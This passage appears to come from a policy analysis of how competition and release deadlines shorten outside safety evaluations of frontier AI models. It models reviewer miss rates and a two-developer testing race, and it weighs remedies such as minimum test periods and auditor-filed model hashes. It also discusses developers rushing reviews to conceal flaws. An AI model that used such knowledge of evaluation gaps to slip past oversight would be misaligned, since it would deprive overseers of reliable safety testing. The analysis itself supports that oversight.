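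Companies can also set deadlines in response to their rivals. This is the best-supported explanation for the short test periods at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 and early 2026. Press reports linked OpenAI's cuts to competition, and Anthropic's policy describes the mechanism. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real", though he also argues that companies can pull one another towards better practices (Amodei, 2026). This evidence is mostly about motive, and nobody seems to have checked whether companies shorten tests when a rival is about to launch.

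A developer may also choose a release date knowing that it will limit its reviewers. There is good evidence that this happens. Anthropic described the arrangement for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice", and it released Opus 4.6 after Apollo had declined to assess it. The evidence that developers choose dates in order to limit reviewers is weak. A developer that wanted to hide bad results would give reviewers less time with the models it was most worried about, but too few test durations have been published to check for this.

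Nothing public suggests that developers agreed with one another to shorten tests. Two companies would be expected to allow similar test periods if each is watching the other. The public agreements aim to increase oversight. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Reviewers can still all miss the same problem without any agreement between companies, because a single developer's release date is enough to rush all the reviewers of that model.

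### What halving the time does

Suppose that a reviewer with 20 working days misses 10% of dangerous flaws, and that the miss rate falls exponentially with time, so that each extra day removes the same fraction of the flaws still undetected. With t days, the miss rate is

q(t) = 0.1^(t/20).

For three reviewers who are otherwise independent, the joint miss rate is the cube of that.

| Working days | Each reviewer misses | All three miss |
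|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.032 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Halving the time roughly triples each reviewer's miss rate and makes all three about 32 times as likely to miss the same flaw. These numbers are illustrative, as is the assumption that miss rates fall exponentially with time. That assumption probably understates how much short tests miss, because evaluators need time to prepare. If each reviewer spends the first five days building experiments and finds nothing until then, and 20 days still gives a miss rate of 0.10, cutting the time to 10 days leaves five useful days instead of 15. Each reviewer then misses 46% of flaws, and 10% of flaws get past all three. Automated tests that find flaws twice as fast would exactly cancel the effect of halving the time, but only for the flaws they can find.

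The time allowed is a shared cause that outsiders can measure and that a stochastic model can include. Suppose that half of all releases get 20 days and half get 10, and that each of three reviewers misses 10% of flaws when given 20 days and 21% on average across all releases. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same flaw with probability 0.009. The true probability is 0.016, because all three are rushed on the same releases. An analyst who ignored time could reproduce this figure with a beta of about 0.04. If every release then got 20 days, the same beta would give a joint miss rate of 0.005, five times the true value. A model with time as an input would correctly give 0.001.

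### A race between two developers

Developers, however, choose how long to test. Two companies are each preparing a model and can test it for two weeks or four. If a company loses $100 million for each dangerous flaw it releases, the miss rates above give an expected loss per flaw of $32 million after two weeks of testing and $10 million after four. The extra two weeks also cost $10 million in delayed sales. A company that launches two weeks before its rival takes $30 million of the rival's business. The table shows one company's result in millions of dollars.

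| | Rival tests for two weeks | Rival tests for four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for two weeks | −32 | −2 |
| Tests for four weeks | −50 | −20 |

The company is $18 million better off with the shorter test, whatever the rival does. The same is true of the rival, so both test for two weeks and lose $32 million each, although both would prefer to test for four weeks and lose $20 million each. This outcome doesn't require either company to deceive anyone or want its reviewers to fail.

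The result depends on the value of launching first. Longer tests prevent $22 million in expected harm and cost $10 million in delay, a net gain of $12 million. If launching first were worth less than that, both companies would test for four weeks without any rule.

The better test length also depends on how much harm a company expects to bear. Once a released flaw would cost it more than about $185 million, the longer test is better even if the rival launches first. This may help explain the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, and early signs that its Astra model might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that new safeguards would guide the pace of its work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, describes additional evaluations that confirmed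 the danger. In *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, putting itself at a competitive disadvantage. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up. Competition evidently doesn't force companies to use short tests.

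Many experts still worry about racing. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. On average, the experts gave "competitive dynamics" a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. The survey's definition already assumed that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so the answers are not evidence that it does.

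### When a minimum test period would help

In the example, a four-week minimum that binds both companies raises each one's payoff from −$32 million to −$20 million. Both should welcome it, which is consistent with Amodei and OpenAI each having called for rules that would also bind their rivals. A one-week minimum would change nothing, because both companies already test for two weeks. A four-week minimum that bound only one company would cost it $18 million without lengthening the other's tests. Breaking the rule when it binds both gains a company $18 million, so a regulator that detects half of all violations would need a fine above $36 million to deter them.

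If most of the harm falls on other people, the companies' interests differ from the public's. Suppose a released flaw costs the company only $30 million. Two more weeks of testing would then save it about $6 million but cost $10 million, so it would stop after two weeks even without a rival. A minimum testing period would still protect the public, but both companies would have reason to oppose it.

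A developer could also comply with the minimum and still give reviewers little chance to test properly, for example by starting the clock on a version that it later changes. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer file a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact contents, with an auditor. The developer could then use that version only for safety tests for a fixed number of days, at first 10 and perhaps eventually 90. The wait would apply even to use inside the company, with exceptions for emergencies. Training could continue during the wait, partly because blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

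Another approach is to schedule reviews independently of launches. METR wants periodic outside assessments of developers' internal AI use to become standard across the industry. Anthropic already publishes risk reports every three to six months, regardless of its release schedule, and asks outside reviewers to comment on them within 30 days. But its policy doesn't yet require the review to finish before the board receives the report. It requires outside review only when a report on the most capable models is heavily redacted or when the trust that helps oversee Anthropic requests a review.

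### Predicting a rushed review

By January 2026, an analyst could have predicted from Anthropic's two previous releases that outside evaluators would have about a week to test the next one. The analyst could not have predicted how often reviewers would miss the same flaw, because nobody had published reviewers' miss rates for tests of different lengths. No one appears to have traced a dangerous flaw in a released model to a short test period.

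There is moderate evidence that competition affected how much time developers allowed for tests, but little evidence that any developer shortened that time to keep testers from finding problems. The pauses of 2026 show that developers can also allow more time when the danger seems greater.

Of the four channels, release deadlines may suit a common-cause model best. Anyone who knows the length of the test period can include it in the common-cause model before the AI model is released. Researchers could measure its effect by planting flaws in a test model and giving reviewers different amounts of time. Planted flaws would not have revealed the concealment in the constructed example, but a reviewer with three days is equally rushed whether a flaw is planted or real. Predicting how test periods would change under a new rule or after a rival's launch still requires a model of the race between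 developers.

The common-cause model would fail if developers rushed reviews of AI models they knew to be flawed. In the example where half of all releases got 10 days of testing, the joint miss rate was 0.016 because flaws were equally common in both halves. If all the flaws were in the rushed half, the rate would be 0.032 with the same average test period.
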